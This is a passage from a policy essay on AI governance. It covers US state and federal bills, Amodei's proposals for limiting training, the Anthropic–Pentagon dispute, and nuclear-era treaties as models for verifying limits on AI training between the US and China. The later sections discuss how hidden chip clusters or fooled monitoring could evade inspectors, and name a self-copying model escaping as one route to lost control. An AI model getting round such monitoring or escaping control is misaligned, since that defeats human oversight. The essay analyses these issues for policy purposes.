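Most of these attempts failed formally, but some succeeded through pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems with a weaker one based on notices. The state had already postponed the original law when xAI and the Justice Department sued, and it replaced the law before it took effect and before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new law dropped many important testing requirements.

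The White House wrote to Utah's Republican Senate leader that a state AI bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" about a proposed freeze.

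The industry reasonably complains that a small company selling nationwide could struggle to follow every state's AI laws. States passed 131 of them in 2025 alone, according to the industry's trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The group also estimates that a single standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption that the group simply assumes. The industry's argument also has little force against laws like SB 53, which bind only a handful of large companies.

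### What the elections changed

From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Their victory has already affected the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier models, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The original bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for these models. Two weeks after the election, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

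Trump could also veto any bill, and he says strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators just to bring most bills to a final vote. Some Republicans support limits, but the Associated Press found no consensus on what a law should contain. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI, which would take work away from their committees.

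The states may move faster. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, won a seat in Congress and can now help decide whether a federal law overrides it.

### When a government wants fewer limits

Governments can also press companies to drop their own limits. Anthropic's contract with the American military ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might serve a foreign enemy. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military.

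Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The order that the White House was considering in May could also have restricted companies' efforts to block government uses of their models, according to National Law Review.

Anthropic kept its limits even though it lost government business and risked losing customers who worked with the military. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept losing business to limit how its AI is used. The dispute also complicates the case for giving governments power over AI models, since an administration could use that power to punish a company for being too careful.

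### Amodei's proposals for training

In June 2026 Amodei proposed rules modelled on aviation. Outside experts would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release. He wrote that AI might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need tougher measures, but that policy shouldn't get ahead of the evidence. Five months later he proposed limits on training and on companies' internal use of their models.

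The FRONTIER Act already contains weaker versions of most of his ideas. The bill covers any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

| Amodei's proposal | What it would require | The FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Assessments before training and internal deployment | Published safety plans that cover internal use, and incident reports |
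| Testing and auditing | Mandatory outside tests, with power to block unsafe models | Licensed assessors for the largest companies, but no block for a poor assessment alone |
| Evaluators inside companies | Access like an employee's | Access for assessors to unredacted records at any time |
| Speed limit on AI improving AI | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build a stronger one | Nothing |
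| Capability thresholds | No further training or deployment unless safety has improved enough | Temporary emergency orders |

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident involving a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the danger existed, and would have to justify the renewal if the company asked for a hearing. A company that defied an order for all 90 days could owe $900 million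 for a single violation.

These safeguards protect companies from a hostile administration, but they make the power hard to use against a slowly growing danger. An official would have to show that a catastrophe was close, and the companies hold most of the evidence. The bill also treats a company's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which allows more valuable models to pose more risk.

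Critics of Amodei's proposals doubt that they would slow AI much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast". Gould and Bostock's figures support that criticism, since they imply that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. A longer wait would delay it more but would also give rivals abroad more time, and no leading bill yet includes even a 60-day wait.

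Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case approval can't work, because nobody knows how to tell reliably what a future model might do. Companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The problem is worst for limits on training. An aviation inspector can examine an aircraft before it flies, but a regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet from the computing power it will use and how earlier models behaved. A rule based on those forecasts would stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, though that is as much a reason for wide safety margins as for having no rule.

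Evaluators inside the companies would partly address Zvi's worry that an unwilling company could comply with reporting rules only on paper. The waiting period also depends on these evaluators, because only someone with access to a company's research could tell whether a new model was already helping to build the next one.

Others doubt Amodei's sincerity. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with much of the essay but says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic did support the three state disclosure laws, so its record is better than that one bill suggests, but none of those laws lets a state block a model. Amodei now wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he has promised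 to make passing his proposals one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests drafting the strong bill Amodei describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

No bill in Congress matches the proposals. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors, but no waiting period, according to Politico. Several lawmakers want to go much further than Amodei. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until similar safeguards exist (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).

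Progress on the existing bills has been slow. Eleven bills on less contentious AI matters cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the time, Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

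### Which limits last

The limits on AI that have held so far tend to protect people from injuries that others can see. They also have a clear boundary, an agency able to enforce them and few influential opponents. Limits that did not hold or never passed usually lacked several of these features.

| Limit | Who is visibly harmed | Boundary | Who loses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images without consent | The person shown | Clear for purpose-built apps | Sellers with few defenders | In force in the EU, with a related law in the United States |
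| Cruise's permits | An injured pedestrian | A permit | One company | Cruise closed its robotaxi business |
| Police face recognition | People wrongly identified | Clear | Police forces | Some bans reversed |
| EU high-risk duties | People who seldom know | Unfinished standards | Many employers, banks and other firms | Postponed before they began |
| Colorado's 2024 law | People who seldom know | "Reasonable care" against discrimination | Many employers and AI companies | Replaced before it began |
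| Limits on training | Nobody yet | Disputed measures of ability | A few very rich companies | No law |

The number of people or companies a limit would hurt seems to matter less than their influence. A limit on frontier training would directly restrain only a few companies, fewer than sell nudification apps, but those few supply much of the growth that governments want to keep. The face recognition bans had a clear boundary and few but powerful opponents, and some of the bans still did not last.

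Both the high-risk duties and Colorado's law gave companies more than a year to prepare, and the companies used much of that time to ask for changes. A limit that takes effect quickly leaves less time for opponents to seek changes, but also for honest companies to comply. New York's RAISE Act, due to start in January 2027, has had a similar waiting period.

These are only a few cases, and most are very recent. The nudification ban has been in force for only days, so it is too early to tell whether it will last, and Italy's order was meant to last only until OpenAI complied. Supporters of training limits also cannot yet point to visible victims, but a disaster could change that. Congress tightened American drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them abroad.

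If there is no disaster, the most useful lesson probably comes from California. Its regulator could stop Cruise's driverless cars within weeks because Cruise needed permission to operate them. When the cars looked unsafe, the company had to satisfy the agency before they could return. Nobody needs permission to train an AI model, so under the FRONTIER Act the government would have to prove the danger before acting, and prove it again every 90 days.

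## Whether rival states could hold each other to a slowdown

If the United States required permission to train a powerful model, American companies would still have Chinese competitors that American law doesn't reach. A government that worries about this will want a limit that covers both countries and a way to check that the other country is complying. Rivals in a trust game need that assurance before either will hold back, so a limit that nobody can check would do little to slow either country.

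### Limits that rivals tried after 1945

Rival states have tried several times to limit dangerous technologies together. Their success depended largely on how easily they could detect cheating and how much a cheater stood to gain.

| Agreement | What other countries could check | What a cheat stood to gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Mines and plants, if inspectors could get in | The atomic bomb | The Soviet Union never accepted it, and tested a bomb in 1949 |
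| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear material at declared sites | A bomb, at the risk of sanctions or losing an ally | Most countries kept to it, and four countries outside it now have weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Almost nothing | A weapon that rivals had given up | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme for nearly 20 years |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | Factories, trade and the air itself | Slightly cheaper chemicals | Countries phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers |

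The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented his plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted that December, and the talks ended without an agreement.

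*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. They attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. That suspicion was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after giving them up. China could see an AI agreement that froze the American lead in much the same way.

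The Non-Proliferation Treaty required less of the strongest countries. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, while the other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. According to the same study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

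The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason more countries don't have nuclear weapons. Countries gave up most of the nuclear programmes that Maas counted in Verfassungsblog, often for their own reasons. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which protected them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. That same year Argentina and Brazil, rivals that had both run secret enrichment programmes, created a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, before either had joined the treaty. This is an encouraging example of rivals checking each other, though by then neither had much to gain from a bomb.

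Inspections can also miss a great deal. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place at a site where the IAEA regularly checked other buildings. Until then the agency had mostly checked what countries declared, and its members later gave it wider powers to search for undeclared activity.

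The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Americans suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. The outside world learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

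The Montreal Protocol succeeded under much easier conditions. A few chemical companies made most of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Scientists could also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

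### What does not carry over to AI

AI has some of the advantages that made the ozone agreement work, since a few companies make the chips needed to train the largest models. But the possible gain from cheating is closer to that of the bomb. Hatz lists further differences from the nuclear case:

- AI is software, which people can copy and send abroad in a way they can't with uranium.
- Private companies lead the work, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.
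- AI changes faster than international institutions usually do. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima.
- Governments don't agree about the danger, and nothing like Hiroshima has made them agree.
- A nuclear weapon has one purpose, but AI has uses throughout the economy, so limits on it affect many more people.

The comparison between chips and uranium has weaknesses. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and nothing in the nuclear case resembles a company publishing a finished model's files for anyone to download. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because knowing which nuclear policies would fail for AI is itself instructive.

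Some researchers in the review doubt that inspectors could ever check AI as reliably as they check nuclear material. Another, Baker, studied where nuclear inspections succeeded and failed, and argued in 2023 that checking AI could be made no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. For that to happen, inspectors would have to concentrate on chips instead of software, and governments would have to develop the methods before they need them.

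### How states could check a limit on training

The most detailed attempt to apply this idea is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development, possibly for decades, while still letting people use existing models. This is much stricter than the pacing Amodei wants, but a government would need most of the same tools to check compliance with either.

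The draft bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ must first show inspectors the code and the data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing. Smaller projects need no permission. To prevent secret training of large models, the draft also requires anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

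An H100 running at half its top speed does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. If C is the number of operations that training requires and n is the number of chips, training therefore takes about

C / (n × 10¹⁵) seconds.

This gives the times in the table below, for the draft's limit and for 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would begin to apply. The last column is Scher and colleagues' judgment.

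| Chips in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | How hard it would be to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy, because of its size and power use |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably easy for intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Probably quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | The draft allows it |

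Inspectors might well miss a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which could break the limit on training operations in under two weeks. But the cluster would need three years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and the limit is low partly to leave this margin. It would have ruled out some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations as the limit allows.

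The margin would shrink as researchers found more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about four years, 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. So the draft also restricts research on more capable general models, enforced through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues call the restriction unfortunate but necessary. This part of the draft most resembles the biological weapons ban, because a few people working on a new idea are much easier to hide than a data centre.

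Chips are easier to track from the factory than to find later. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on these processors. Under the draft, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and countries outside the coalition would find it very hard to buy any. China's own chip industry is the main complication, since inspectors could watch it only with China's consent.

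Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If these checks didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips that could reliably monitor their own use, even if a government tried to defeat the monitoring, were probably two to five years away.

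Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Under a 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving certain factories. The START treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and the two sides shared the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. But START left each country with up to 6,000 warheads, so a few hidden ones would have changed little. Scher and colleagues think one secret superintelligence could be enough to destroy everyone. If so, AI inspectors would have to do better than nuclear inspectors, even though AI is harder to detect.

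Inspectors would also see things that companies and armies want to hide. A Chinese official who checked an American training run would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and inspecting a military data centre would be an even bigger problem. Hatz describes a study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that the more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because sharing it could expose sensitive information. The draft limits this risk by having inspectors read code and data on site and barring them from taking any data away.

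Even perfect inspections can only reveal cheating. A country that openly left the agreement would still have its data centres, and the table suggests that it could train a very large model within two weeks if it had 100,000 chips. Destroying the chips would give other countries perhaps a decade or more to react, but it would also end the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on enforcement, which would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the other country's project. They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

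A slowdown would be easier to police than a permanent ban, because a small breach would matter less. If two countries agreed only to wait several months between generations of models, each would need to notice a large secret training run early enough to respond. The draft's checks on large data centres and new chips, which seem to be its most reliable, might be enough for that.

### How governments could lose the option

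Governments that don't want to limit AI now may want to later, and by then it may be too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder or impossible, and assesses how easily governments could undo each one.

| What goes wrong | Almost impossible to undo | Difficult to undo | Possible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of the hardware | | Existing chips spread too widely; factories in too many places make new ones | Owners learn to fool the monitoring |
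| Limits on computing stop working | Training becomes more efficient; a new kind of AI needs far less computing | Developers train models across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models exist | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one that can run and copy itself gets out | | |
| Politics gets in the way | | Society depends on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | Companies lobby against limits; states refuse inspectors; nobody punishes cheating |

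The most important step in Barnett's argument is that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to watch small groups of chips all over the world as well as the big data centres. A leading model that anyone can download takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No known method can prove that every copy of a model is gone, so rivals might not believe a country that trained a dangerous model and then really deleted it.

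This makes the timing of a limit more important than its strictness. An agreement reached before anyone trains a dangerous model would have to cover a few large sites, but a later one might have to cover anyone with a small server. Any agreement would also need rules on publishing model files, which Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI often do.

Barnett sees several of these changes already under way. Smugglers and legitimate dealers are spreading chips to more countries, companies keep publishing better ways to train a model across distant sites, and the leading developers are trying to automate their own research. Barnett wants governments to act now by tracking existing chips, building location reporting into new ones, keeping control of chip factories concentrated and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These measures would leave governments able to stop AI development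 later without stopping it now.

Barnett works for MIRI, which openly favours a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction. The ratings in the table are Barnett's judgments, and nobody has measured how hard each change would be to reverse.

A sceptic can accept most of the list and still doubt that governments need to hurry. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. That makes it sensible to act early if doing so has few downsides, but it also means that nobody can show the point is near, and someone could have made the same argument in any recent year. One of Barnett's proposals, discouraging sales of AI chips to small buyers so that they rent from large cloud companies instead, would also increase the concentration of power over AI that David Sacks warns about. Frontier models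 keep needing more computing power, so governments should be able to detect the training of the newest ones for some time.

Barnett would reply to that last point that danger depends on what a model can do, not on whether it is the newest. If a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability, cheaper training will eventually let people whom nobody is watching reach that level. The sceptic's objection about costs is stronger. Tracking chips is worth doing anyway, because the United States already limits chip exports and needs to catch smugglers. Discouraging small purchases is much harder to justify unless a government already expects to need a halt.

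Keeping chip factories in few hands may also conflict with reaching an agreement. American export controls slow China's chip industry, but they give China a reason to build a supply chain that foreigners can't see. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought China was probably many years behind.

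Countries could also slow each other down without any agreement, by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project. One version, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, adapts the Cold War idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. Barnett and Scher doubt that such a balance would last. Each country would have to be able to monitor and damage the other's projects, while both kept criminals and terrorists from stealing the models. They rate the risk of war in this situation as high.

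### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration in September 2026. President Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington that month and in Shenzhen in November. Very little of what they agreed about AI is in writing.

| Date in 2026 | What the two sides announced | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| September | Regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for AI incidents | A White House fact sheet, and both governments confirmed the channel |
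| 19 November | More cooperation on AI, with AI always under human control | China's account of the meeting |
| 20 November | No major military operation without a human involved, according to Bessent | None |
| 20 November | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | None |

The fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) promised another exchange by November and called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

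Some people compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison offers some hope, because less than two months later the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. But they had already been negotiating over tests for years, and they left out underground explosions because those were hard to detect. The AI channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it gives neither side a way to check what the other is training.

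In November Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore create guardrails. This was a change, because he had long insisted that regulating AI would help China. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent called the understanding on military decisions very important, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. The same article quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would seem to rule out an international inspectorate.

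Both leaders also kept competing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. When Trump announced the guardrails at a press conference, he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In that article, Chinese trade economist Cui Fan says the United States seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

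China's position on nuclear weapons suggests how it might respond to a proposed AI slowdown. In Shenzhen it joined the United States and Russia in promising dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Global Times, a state newspaper, called three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. China might likewise refuse to freeze AI abilities while it is behind, an objection close to the Soviet one to the Baruch Plan. It would gain more from a slowdown that let it catch up, but Washington would find that kind hardest to accept.

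On 9 November a wider group of six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The United States and China are the two countries that matter most, and the companies that did sign had mostly promised similar things already.

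On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement. A year would be very quick compared with earlier treaties. Countries took two and a half years to get from a general convention on the ozone layer to the Montreal Protocol, and the START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

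The United States and China could move faster by themselves, but their relations may worsen before they improve. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect Beijing to answer further American restrictions in kind. Guo Shan, a research economist, adds that Trump has less room to deliver on his promises now that his party has lost Congress. But the election may have made a deal on AI easier, because many of the Democrats who won want stricter limits than Trump does.
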